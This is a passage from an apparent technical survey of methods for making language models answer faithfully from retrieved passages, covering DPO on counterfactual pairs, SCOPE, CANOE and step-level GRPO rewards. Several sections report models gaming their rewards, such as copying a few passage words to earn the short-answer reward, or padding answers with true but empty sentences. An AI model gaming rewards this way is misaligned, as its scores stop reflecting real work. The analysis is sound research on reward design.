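| ProbeRAG | Train a probe, then fine-tune | Split the passage and read each sentence separately |
| SPARK | Train the gates | One small calculation per layer |
| Minder and colleagues' direction | Learn it from paired prompts | One vector operation |

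All four require the model's weights and code that can change its internal activity, so they don't work through a commercial chat interface, even one that returns logits. The interventions described here ran on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models need separate tests.

For a strict system on an open-weight model, ordinary fine-tuning is a sensible baseline, since it accounts for most of ParamMute's gain. If an engineer then adds suppression or steering, the test set should include questions without a passage, to reveal lost knowledge, and questions whose passage lacks the answer. ParamMute's training always supplied a passage containing the answer, so it didn't teach the model to decline when the answer is missing.

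## Training on pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model a passage, a question and the right answer, and makes that answer more probable. If the model already learned the answer in earlier training, it can raise that probability either by using the passage better or by relying more on its memory. Preference training adds a worse answer and trains the model to favor the right one over it. When the passage contradicts the model's memory, the better answer comes from the passage and the worse one from memory, so relying on memory no longer helps.

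### Why ordinary fine-tuning may not be enough

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, can first strengthen and then weaken the model's reliance on supplied passages. They trained Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets and repeatedly tested them during training on text that contradicted their memory. For Llama-2-7B trained on the TULU dataset, the share of answers that followed the text rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training data once. Average scores on standard tests, which included ordinary SQuAD passages, kept rising after the peak, so an engineer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline.

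Goyal and colleagues explain the decline by distinguishing two kinds of training example. In the first kind, the model needs the passage to answer. For example, the passage mentions that Emmy loved playing the violin, the question is which instrument she played, and the model has no stored information about Emmy. In the second kind, the model can answer from memory, as it can if the passage is about Einstein instead. Early in training, the model makes larger errors on the first kind, so those examples have more influence on its weights and it learns to use the passage. Once those errors shrink, examples of the second kind have more influence, and the model can reduce its errors on them by relying more on memory.

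They derived this pattern mathematically for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. In full-sized models, reliance on context still fell when they removed training facts that overlapped with the test, and when every training example came with context. Prompts telling the model to prioritize the context didn't prevent the fall either.

If examples like Einstein's cause the decline, one remedy is to edit their passages so that answering from memory would be wrong. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* cites this finding as the reason for adding counterfactual passages to ProbeRAG's training data. Goyal and colleagues found that adding such passages helped only on tasks similar to the added data.

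Later studies suggest that the effect depends on how the conflicting text is presented. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They gave the models a false claim, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", either alone or within a short, coherent passage. The table shows how often each model followed the claim, in percent.

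| Model | Single sentence, base → tuned | Coherent passage, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 → 26.3 | 98.3 → 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 → 22.0 | 100.0 → 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 → 36.9 | 99.7 → 99.2 |

Retrieved documents look more like the coherent passages than the single sentences, so instruction tuning may harm RAG less than the single-sentence results suggest. But the base models were already close to 100% on coherent passages, so the test could not have shown an improvement. The single-sentence results also don't hold for every tuned model. Jeripity Venkata found that GPT-5.5 adopted such sentences about 98% of the time.

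Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models lose some of their ability to use supplied text when the input is put in a chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's turn from the model's. The paper's 2024 preprint reports that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on text from the user, which may teach models to give that text less weight. Marking the examples that do depend on user text with a special indicator improved performance on tasks that require reading.

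Training on more examples with passages also has drawbacks. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) found that it made models depend more on the supplied text and less on memory. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Qwen3 models trained this way became more accurate when a passage supported the right answer, but generally less accurate when there was no passage or when the passage contradicted the right answer. Losing accuracy when the passage is wrong is acceptable in a system meant to answer strictly from context, but a general loss of ability is not. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), such training made Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, more faithful but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%.

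### Building one ConFiQA item

In December 2024, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, introduced both a preference-training method and ConFiQA, the dataset it uses. One item concerns Bobby Moore, who captained England to victory in the 1966 World Cup. Bi and colleagues built it as follows:

1. They took two linked facts from Wikidata, a public database. Moore was a citizen of the United Kingdom, and the head of state of the United Kingdom is Charles III.
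2. They replaced the object of each fact with another of the same type. Moore became a citizen of the United States, and its head of state became Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician.
3. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of about 100 words containing true facts, and a program then swapped in the false ones. The edited passage calls Moore an American who helped the American team win in 1966.
4. GPT-4 wrote a question that names only the start of the chain: who is the head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship?
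5. Sentence templates turned the false facts into a faithful answer, ending with Komšić, and the true facts into a "stubborn" one, ending with Charles III.

ConFiQA has three parts of 6,000 items each. In the single-fact part, each question needs one fact, which the passage states falsely. In the other two parts, each question needs two to four linked facts, and the passage states one of them falsely in one part and all of them in the other. The Moore item comes from the part where all the facts are false. Bi and colleagues chose subjects from heavily visited Wikipedia pages so that models would probably remember the true answers.

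The swapping garbles some passages. In one, a Hindi film is set "United States of America the streets of Mumbai". A model trained to follow such text may learn to accept sentences that a careful reader would question.

### The preference loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on each pair with this loss:

loss = −log σ(β · [r(y_f) − r(y_s)])

r(y) = log π(y | c, x) − log π_ref(y | c, x)

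Here y_f is the faithful answer, y_s is the stubborn one, and π(y | c, x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a whole answer y, given passage c and question x. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before training, so the log-ratio r(y) measures how much training has changed the probability of an answer. The function σ is the sigmoid, and β scales the difference between the two log-ratios. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference before the loss levels off.

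Suppose β is 0.1, the faithful answer has a log-ratio of +2, and the stubborn one has a log-ratio of −3. The faithful answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as before training, and the stubborn one is about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, its sigmoid is 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a loss of 0.47, but the faithful answer is then about a third as probable as it was before training. Engineers should therefore track the probability of the faithful answer as well as the loss.

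Both answers in Moore's item begin by stating that he is a citizen of "United", and the probabilities of these shared words cancel out in the formula. Training therefore acts on the answers from the point where they first differ, the choice between "States" and "Kingdom", which is where the passage and the model's memory conflict. Fine-tuning on the faithful answer alone spreads its effect over every word, including the template's wording.

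### What Context-DPO achieved

Bi and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models, all now several generations old. They compared the results with those from the attributed prompt, the combined opinion-based and instructed prompt, and fine-tuning on the faithful answers alone. The table shows the percentage of replies on the single-fact part of ConFiQA that gave the passage's answer without also mentioning the true answer.

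| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 61.5 | 35.8 | 39.3 | 24.0 |
| Attributed prompt | 72.0 | 25.7 | 44.4 | 38.3 |
| Combined prompt | 77.3 | 32.7 | 60.3 | 58.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.2 | 36.9 | 39.4 | 24.8 |
| Context-DPO | 92.3 | 69.7 | 78.6 | 74.3 |

Qwen2-7B's share of memorised answers fell from 43.3% to 11.6%. On passages with several false facts, its share of answers taken from the passage rose from 10.0% to 54.9%.

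The attributed prompt, which adds "based on the given text" to the question, made Llama-3-8B less faithful. Its share of memorised answers also fell, from 44.3% to 41.0%, so most of the lost passage answers became replies that matched neither the passage nor the model's memory, or that mentioned the passage's answer only to reject it. On edited Natural Questions passages, the same phrase raised the model's share of passage answers from 60.7% to 86.3%. A prompt's effect on the same model can therefore differ between datasets.

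Fine-tuning on the faithful answers raised the scores by less than two points. Bi and colleagues conclude that this kind of training doesn't teach models the general aim of being faithful. That is unlikely to be true in general, because ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of ParamMute's large gain on ConFiQA. The small gain here more likely means that this baseline's training barely took effect.

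Bi and colleagues checked whether the training had damaged the models' knowledge by testing them without passages on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On its main multiple-choice score, Qwen2-7B rose from 42.8% to 43.0%, Llama-3-8B gained 0.6 points, Llama-2-7B lost 1.2 and Mistral-7B lost 2.0. This suggests little general damage, but a test without passages can't show how the models treat passages that are wrong or lack the answer. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they had not extensively tested the method in ordinary RAG.

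### Whether the training transfers

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced CANOE, the reinforcement-learning method covered in the next section, and tested Context-DPO as a baseline. They also fine-tuned models on 10,000 of their own synthetic examples, half of them counterfactual. In the table, ConFiQA scores are exact matches, and FaithEval means its counterfactual science questions. The other two columns count replies that contain the right answer. FollowRAG uses real retrieved passages, some of which don't contain the right answer.

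| Model | Training | ConFiQA | Same questions, ordinary passages | FaithEval | FollowRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 49.2 | 59.3 | 52.0 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 59.9 | 43.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Context-DPO | 66.3 | 59.5 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.5 | 68.4 | 56.1 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 62.8 | 76.6 | 50.3 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Context-DPO | 64.5 | 78.2 | 45.7 | 43.7 |

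Context-DPO raised Llama-3-8B's score on ConFiQA by 17 points but lowered its score on FaithEval by 14.5. Both tests measure faithfulness by counting the passage's answer as correct even when it is false. ConFiQA requires the model to find a name in a short description and repeat it, while FaithEval requires it to follow several paragraphs of invented evidence and choose the option they support. Training on swapped names gives little practice at following such evidence, and it may also have made the model worse at multiple-choice questions in general. Testing the model on FaithEval's science questions with true passages would help separate these explanations.

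The fall doesn't appear in every test. In the previous section's comparisons, Context-DPO barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's FaithEval score and raised Llama-3-8B's share of passage answers on CoFaithfulQA by only about two points. Its large gains across these tests came on data that resembled its training data.

The comparison also weakens the claim that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't work. On ConFiQA, fine-tuning came within two points of Context-DPO for both models. Preference training had its clearest advantage on real retrieved passages, where it lowered scores less than fine-tuning, which more than halved Llama-3-8B's score. But the two methods used different training data, so the choice of loss may not explain the whole difference.

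Absolute scores on ConFiQA depend heavily on the set-up. Bi and colleagues measured 12.1% for GPT-4o on the single-fact part, while Si and colleagues, using different prompts and a less strict scoring rule, measured 52.2%. A gain is therefore meaningful only against a baseline measured with the same set-up.

### What always rewarding the edited passage can teach

In every ConFiQA pair, the better answer is in the passage and is false, while the worse answer is in the model's memory and is true. An engineer hopes that the model will learn to answer from the passage, but other rules fit these pairs equally well:

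- Give the name that stands where the answer should be. This fails when the passage contains a name of the right type but doesn't answer the question.
- Give an answer that contradicts memory. This fails when the passage is true.
- Never decline. No training pair contradicts this rule, because every passage has an answer.

Si and colleagues' results count against the second rule, since neither model did worse on ordinary passages after Context-DPO. The results don't settle the other two rules. FollowRAG includes passages without the answer, but it gives no credit for declining to answer. Zhang and colleagues found in their training experiments that more examples with answers led to more over-answering, so training on pairs like these could have the same effect.

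### Matched contexts in SCOPE

In August 2026, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, tackled a similar problem from the opposite direction. Their method, SCOPE, trains a model to keep a correct answer when the context is misleading, so it suits a truth-seeking policy. (An unrelated method for summaries has the same name.)

Each question comes in four versions. One asks for the fuel cost of driving to a town 200 km away and back, at 6 litres per 100 km and $2 per litre. The answer is $48, and a likely mistake is $24, the cost of driving one way.

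| Version | Added context |
|---|---|
| Clean | None |
| Misleading | The official answer key gives 24 |
| Correct | The official answer key gives 48 |
| Irrelevant | The printed solutions leave this entry blank |

Sun, Chow and colleagues looked for questions that the model answered wrongly when given the misleading version. They used the wrong answer as the rejected one in each pair, and the preferred one was usually the model's own correct answer to the clean version. They used the same pair with all four versions, in equal shares, and trained with the standard DPO loss and β = 0.1. Most training runs took about three hours on eight A800 GPUs.

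They tested the models on MIST, a separate set of 1,000 questions in the same four versions. The results are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Method | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Warning in the prompt | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | DPO, misleading version only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 |
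| Qwen3-4B | SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Warning in the prompt | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO, misleading version only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 |

Training only on contexts with misleading hints made Llama 14.5 points less accurate with a correct hint than with no hint. Llama trained with SCOPE resisted misleading hints about as well, but a correct hint still raised its accuracy by 8 points. For Qwen, the two methods differed much less, and a warning in the prompt gave nearly the same resistance without training. Each method had a single training run, so differences of one or two points mean little.

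Matching the pairs also helped. When Sun, Chow and colleagues used unmatched or random pairs instead, Qwen's accuracy with misleading contexts fell from 80.7% to 72.7%.

A weakness of SCOPE is that the better answer is the same in all four versions, so a model could satisfy most of the pairs by ignoring the context and solving the problem alone. The test results show that Llama didn't learn to ignore the context, but the training data did little to prevent it. At most 82 of Qwen's 1,393 training questions were ones it couldn't answer correctly without help. The pairs therefore give little practice at using a correct passage to override a wrong memory.

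A strict system needs training pairs in which the better answer depends on the passage. The same question can appear with a passage edited to give a false answer, an ordinary passage that gives the true answer, and a passage that lacks the answer. The model should give the passage's answer in the first two cases and refuse in the third, so a model that ignores the passage can't get all three right.

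### A larger supply of edited passages

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, April 2026) provides much of the material for such pairs. The dataset has 99,094 questions, about half from SQuAD and half from TriviaQA. A program finds the answer in the passage, checks that it is a name, date, number or similar item, and replaces it with another of the same type from a bank of 76,953. Each entry keeps the original passage and answer beside the edited ones, so an engineer can build an edited pair and an ordinary pair from the same question. Every passage contains an answer to its question.

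Ju and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the dataset, and their paper shows several flaws in it. The program doesn't update pronouns or abbreviations, and it replaces every occurrence of a name. Replacing "Chicago" with "Amritsar" gave one passage an "Amritsar, Illinois" and the "Amritsar White Sox". In another published example, the expected answer is Sri Lanka, but the excerpt from the edited passage still names the Maldives. If the full passage has the same error, training on that item would reward an answer the passage contradicts. The quality audit used automatic checks on 200 items, all from the SQuAD half, so an engineer should read a sample from both halves.

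The ready-made split is also risky because Ju and colleagues split the questions at random, and SQuAD has several questions per paragraph. Versions of the same paragraph can therefore appear in both the training and test sets, and a model could score well partly because it has seen the text before.

### Mixing the pairs and choosing what to hold out

For a strict context-only system, the results above suggest a mix like this:

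| Passage | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | The passage's answer | The memorised answer |
| Ordinary | The passage's answer | A refusal or a wrong answer |
| Evidence removed | A refusal | The memorised answer or another guess |

None of these studies tested this mix. Equal shares are a reasonable start, since SCOPE used them, but Sun, Chow and colleagues fixed the shares in advance and didn't search for better ones. The third row needs a larger share if the trained model answers when it should decline, and the second row needs one if the model declines too often. If the system is meant to give true answers, the preferred answer in the first row should be the true one, and the data should also include questions that the model gets wrong from memory but could answer correctly from a true passage.

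Where possible, the worse answers should be mistakes the model actually makes, as in SCOPE. Context-DPO's templates may produce sentences the model would almost never write, and making those even less likely changes its behavior little. The pairs should also cover the kinds of answers users will need, such as longer replies and conclusions drawn from several sentences.

No paragraph should appear in both the training and test data, even in a different edited version, and some subjects and relations should appear only in the test data. At least one whole format should also be kept out of training, because Context-DPO's loss on FaithEval appeared only when the format changed. The tests should also include ordinary passages, passages without the answer, questions without any passage, and general requests.

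An engineer should run these tests at regular intervals and keep the intermediate versions of the model, because the decline Goyal and colleagues found means the last version may not be the most faithful.

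## Reinforcement learning with rewards for faithful answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, and a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. This saves the work of writing a better and a worse answer to every prompt in advance, which preference training requires. However, the model may learn any behavior that raises the reward, including behavior the engineer didn't intend.

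### How GRPO turns scores into updates

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. It repeats four steps for each question and passage:

1. The model samples a group of answers.
2. A reward function gives each answer a number, r_i.
3. A program calculates each answer's advantage, which says how far its reward lies above or below the group's average: A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
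4. An update to the weights makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative ones less probable.

Suppose an edited passage says that Super Mario comes from South Korea. The model must write its reasoning, a long answer and a short answer. It earns one point if the short answer is South Korea, one if the long answer conveys the same fact, and one for the right format. If four responses score 3, 2, 2 and 1, the mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71.

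| Short answer | Long answer | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Names South Korea | Right | 3 | +1.41 |
| South Korea | Says only that Mario is a game character | Right | 2 | 0 |
| Japan | Names Japan | Right | 1 | −1.41 |
| South Korea | Names South Korea | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

The model learns only from differences in reward within the group. If all four answers had earned 2 points, every advantage would have been zero. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong are therefore of little use for training.

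The update maximises the following quantity, averaged over the group:

min[w_i · A_i, clip(w_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

w_i is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model sampled it. With ε at 0.2, raising w_i above 1.2 for a good answer or lowering it below 0.8 for a bad one doesn't increase the objective any further, which limits how much a single group can change the model. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from those of a frozen copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

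### Four kinds of synthetic question

CANOE (Si et al., 2025) trains models with GRPO on 10,000 questions that no person had to write or label. Si and colleagues took facts from Wikidata and had GPT-4o write a question and a passage for each.

| Kind | Items | What the passage contains |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2,000 | A plain statement of the answer |
| Reasoning-required | 2,000 | Two to four linked facts that lead to the answer |
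| Inconsistent | 1,000 | Text from up to three items, in random order |
| Counterfactual | 5,000 | A false answer, in a passage built in one of the three ways above |

The "inconsistent" passages don't necessarily contradict each other, as FaithEval's do. They mix relevant text with text about other facts.

CANOE uses the three rewards from the Super Mario example, each worth 0 or 1. A program checks the short answer by exact match and the format by looking for the right tags. Long answers are harder to check automatically, so the program scores them indirectly. It replaces the passage with the model's long answer and gives the model the question again. If the model then produces the right short answer, the long answer gets a reward of 1.

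### Why rewarding short answers wasn't enough

Si and colleagues first tried GRPO with these questions but no reward for long answers. The model learned to copy a few words from the passage whatever the user asked for. It replied "Ballet" when asked for the type and definition of a dance, and "Comedy clubs" when asked to summarise an article about a struggling comedy club.

The answer to every training question was a few words that appeared in the passage, so the model could easily earn the reward by copying them. Nothing in training favoured full sentences. GPT-4o's average rating of the model's long responses fell from 64.3 to 23.5, whereas CANOE raised it to 79.7. The automatic faithfulness score couldn't detect the problem, because the passage nearly always supports words copied from it.

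On short-answer tasks, though, plain GRPO raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy from 51.9% to 66.6%. The full method reached 73.1%, so most of the gain came without the proxy reward.

A model could earn the proxy reward every time by copying the whole passage as its long answer. Si and colleagues tried adding a length reward to prevent this, but left it out because it made no significant difference to the results. A long answer can also earn the reward while containing unsupported claims, as long as the right short answer can still be recovered from it. And with an ordinary passage, the model may answer the second question from memory, even if the long answer is useless. The counterfactual half of the data guards against this, since the model's memory then gives the wrong answer.

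### Results on eleven tasks

Si and colleagues tested CANOE on eight short-answer and three long-answer datasets. The first five rows of the table give the percentage of responses with the right answer, and the fifth of these is an average over four question sets. The last three rows give the percentage of responses in which a checking model found no unsupported statement.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
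|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 58.2 → 80.9 | 61.0 → 75.2 |
| Same questions, ordinary passages | 59.3 → 84.9 | 68.4 → 83.5 |
| Edited Natural Questions passages | 45.2 → 73.4 | 68.2 → 76.4 |
| FaithEval, counterfactual | 52.0 → 74.6 | 56.1 → 70.5 |
| FollowRAG | 44.8 → 51.7 | 45.3 → 50.2 |
| Summaries (XSum) | 64.2 → 74.4 | 63.4 → 72.4 |
| Simplified text (WikiLarge) | 77.1 → 84.4 | 57.8 → 86.1 |
| Long answers (CLAPNQ) | 58.5 → 64.9 | 61.2 → 65.2 |

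Scores rose on every task. The paper's headline result for Llama is an average gain of 22.6 points, measured by exact match where possible. Almost nine of those points come from ConFiQA's questions with ordinary passages, where exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, largely because the model learned to answer briefly. When any reply containing the right answer is counted as correct, the average gain is 16.2 points. The paper's comparisons with GPT-4o and o1 are now only of historical interest.

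ConFiQA is also close to the training data, since Si and colleagues took their facts from the same popular Wikipedia subjects and 41 relations. FaithEval is a better test of transfer, because CANOE's training included no multiple-choice questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same items lowered Llama's score, so the training method seems to matter as well as the data. But CANOE's prompt also makes the model reason before it answers, which may explain part of the difference.

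CANOE raised FaithEval scores by only about three points in the ProbeRAG experiments described earlier, which used ConFiQA questions for training. The different training data may be the reason, but the result suggests that engineers shouldn't count on a gain of 20 points.

Si and colleagues also replaced parts of the data with simpler items. Without the counterfactual passages, Llama's short-answer accuracy fell from 73.1% to 67.8%, so about three-quarters of the gain remained. Removing the reasoning or inconsistent items lowered accuracy by three to four points. Adding more than 10,000 items brought little further improvement for this model.

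CANOE's main gap is that every training passage contains an answer, so the model never receives an accuracy reward for declining to answer. One published example shows the possible effect. The model was asked what Greeks say when they break plates, and the retrieved text described a sitcom character who breaks plates and shouts "Opa!" The original Qwen2.5-7B replied that the passages didn't contain the answer, which Si and colleagues marked as wrong. After CANOE training, the model inferred that "Opa!" might be the usual phrase. Under a strict context-only policy, the refusal is arguably the better reply.

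### Right answers from unsupported steps

A reward for the final answer applies to the whole response, so when a model guesses correctly, training also reinforces the faulty reasoning that preceded the guess. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, June 2026) is a benchmark of step-by-step answers from ten models to logic exams and questions that require several facts. In its test set, 49.5% of the responses with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. The test set consists of cases that were hard to judge, so the figure may differ for ordinary responses.

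Small reasoning models have a particularly large gap between the faithfulness of their answers and that of their reasoning. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on questions about news articles. The article supported 67.4% of the model's answers, but only 6% of its reasoning traces were free of unsupported sentences. Some of the unsupported sentences were harmless transitions. When they counted only the sentences that mattered most for the answer, 39.1% of the traces were free of errors.

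To see whether such errors matter when the answer is right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 turn the unsupported sentences into new questions. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of them. That figure probably overstates the danger, because GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each case and they kept the one that caused the most errors.

Rewarding only final answers can make a model's reasoning less faithful. During ordinary GRPO training, the DeepSeek model's answers became more faithful while its reasoning became less so. Pham and colleagues saw a similar decline in two of the three models they trained.

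### Who labels each step

To reward individual steps, a system needs a label for every sentence of every sampled answer. People can't label all these sentences during training, so all three projects use a model to label them.

| Method | Labeller | What it checks each step against |
|---|---|---|
| FaithRL | Llama-3.3-70B | The dataset's annotated evidence |
| Nie and colleagues' method | HHEM-2.1, a hallucination classifier | The whole supplied passage |
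| GRACE's reward model | A Qwen3 model trained on GRACE | The whole supplied passage |

In February 2026, Gui, Li and colleagues published a method called *FaithRL*, and Nie and colleagues released another method with the same name.

Three open-weight models labelled the 29,612 steps in GRACE's training set, most of which came from responses on which all three models agreed. For the test set, Pham and colleagues chose responses on which the models disagreed and had people label the 2,044 steps. Four annotators worked in pairs, with both members of a pair judging each step independently, and a fifth person settled disagreements within pairs. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82.

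On those steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 score of 81.5 for detecting unfaithful ones, and Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5. Qwen3-8B scored 49.6 before training on GRACE and 71.2 after. Most steps are easier to judge, but a small labeller will still give many wrong rewards on difficult ones.

### Giving credit sentence by sentence

FaithRL first scores the whole response. Gui and colleagues measure how often the untrained model is correct (x₀) and how often it gives a wrong or unsupported answer (y₀). A correct response receives a reward of y₀, a needless refusal receives 0, and a wrong answer receives −x₀. Refusing counts as correct when the evidence is missing.

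On MuSiQue, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B was correct 54.1% of the time and wrong 32.8% of the time, so a correct answer would earn +0.328 and a wrong one −0.541. If the model knows that a question is answerable, a guess has a positive expected reward only when its chance of being right exceeds 0.541 / (0.541 + 0.328), or 62%. For Qwen2.5-7B, which made fewer errors before training, the threshold is 78%.

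However, GRPO's normalisation often makes the exact reward values irrelevant. When a group contains only two kinds of outcome, the advantages are the same whatever the rewards, as long as the better outcome earns more. This is always the case for unanswerable questions, which allow only a correct refusal or a wrong answer. The exact values matter only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and needless refusals.

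FaithRL then uses the step labels to credit only the supported sentences when a response has a positive advantage, and to penalize only the unsupported sentences when the advantage is negative. Training therefore doesn't reinforce a bad step that happened to lead to a correct answer, or discourage sound steps that came before a mistake at the end.

Nie and colleagues intervene while the model is still producing samples. When the classifier finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the response just before that sentence and has the model continue from there. Both versions stay in the group, and because they share the same beginning, the difference in their rewards comes from the part that changed.

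The sentences also receive direct rewards. If the final answer is wrong, every part of the reasoning gets −1. If it is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported one gets −1, before any penalties. A model can exploit this by writing sentences that are true but add nothing. Nie and colleagues therefore reduce the reward when a sentence closely resembles an earlier one, and the reduction grows with each repeat. A separate penalty covers repeated phrases.

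### What the step rewards changed

Gui and colleagues trained on MuSiQue and tested on three question sets, each with answerable and unanswerable versions. They report that FaithRL raised Llama's overall rate of correct responses from 80.7% with ordinary GRPO to 84.3%. That figure combines right answers with right refusals. Separating them, and averaging over the three sets, gives these percentages:

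| Model | Training | Right answer, answerable | Declined, answerable | Declined, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56.2 | 14.7 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 80.2 | 6.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | FaithRL | 77.0 | 11.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 49.3 | 32.0 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 78.2 | 5.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FaithRL | 70.7 | 20.7 | 94.1 |

FaithRL improved refusals but gave fewer right answers than ordinary GRPO when the evidence was present. On MuSiQue, Qwen declined to answer 36.7% of the answerable questions. That trade-off might be acceptable in a legal or medical system, but probably not at a general help desk.

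The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during Qwen's training with FaithRL but barely changed with ordinary GRPO. On grade-school mathematics problems, the model trained with FaithRL got 86.9% correct, against 72.3% with GRPO. Gui and colleagues don't compare these scores with the untrained model's, so the gap could partly reflect GRPO making the model worse.

The next table gives the other two projects' results in percent. Each cell lists the scores of the untrained model, then GRPO with a reward for the final answer only, then GRPO with step rewards. "Faithful" is the share of answers that the passage supports in Nie and colleagues' tests, and the share of steps that it supports in Pham and colleagues' tests. In the GRACE rows, F1 is for questions that require several facts.

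| Test | Model | Faithful | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | DeepSeek, 1.5B | 66.2 / 77.3 / 79.8 | 44.9 / 38.7 / 62.3 |
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 80.0 / 83.5 | 60.2 / 63.7 / 65.1 |
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 81.8 / 91.5 | 69.3 / 69.9 / 73.7 |
| GRACE | Qwen3-1.7B | 67.7 / 63.6 / 74.6 | 17.7 / 39.1 / 40.1 |
| GRACE | Qwen3-4B | 77.3 / 77.7 / 78.7 | 49.1 / 53.8 / 55.2 |
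| GRACE | Qwen3-8B | 78.3 / 76.1 / 79.1 | 53.2 / 60.2 / 63.5 |

Step rewards beat final-answer rewards in every row. But in four of the six cases, faithfulness rose by only about one to two points over the untrained models. In those four cases, the main benefit was better answers without the loss of faithfulness that ordinary GRPO often caused.

The reliability of these scores depends partly on the judge. Pham and colleagues' faithfulness scores in the table come from Qwen3.5-27B, one of the three models that labelled the reward model's training data, so the training may have taught the models to satisfy that judge. A Gemma judge gave similar results, but another Gemma model had also helped label the data. Nie and colleagues used one model to reward steps and another, Qwen3-32B, to check the reasoning. Among responses with correct answers, unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for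 the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B.

Most of the improvement from Nie and colleagues' method came from resampling. Without it, the DeepSeek model's share of faithful answers fell from 79.8% to 67.2%, about where it had started. Removing the penalty for uninformative sentences lowered the share by only two points.

FaithRL used a modest 13.7% more GPU time than ordinary GRPO. Nie and colleagues' method used less GPU time than GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B (29 GPU-hours compared with 36) because the model wrote much shorter responses.

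### Balancing answers and refusals

Zhang and colleagues, who built PFaithBench, also used GRPO to study how the training data affects refusals. When the passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the model received a reward of +1 for refusing and −1 for any answer. When the passage did contain enough, the reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a refusal.

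These rewards imply a threshold for answering. Let s be the chance that the passage is sufficient, and p the chance that the model's answer is right if it is. Answering earns s · p − (1 − s) on average, and declining earns (1 − s) − s. Answering therefore pays when:

s > 2 / (3 + p)

If p is 0.8, the model should answer when s, the probability that the passage is sufficient, is at least 53%. But if every training passage is sufficient, s is always 1 and declining never gets a higher expected reward than answering, so training doesn't reward the model for checking whether evidence is missing.

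Zhang and colleagues varied the share of training examples with sufficient passages. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are percentages averaged over the benchmark's four parts. Strict accuracy requires the right response to both passages.

| Sufficient passages in training | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.7 | 8.7 | 33.4 |
| 0% | 5.1 | 74.4 | 0.0 |
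| 25% | 16.3 | 15.7 | 52.8 |
| 50% | 13.1 | 14.5 | 62.2 |
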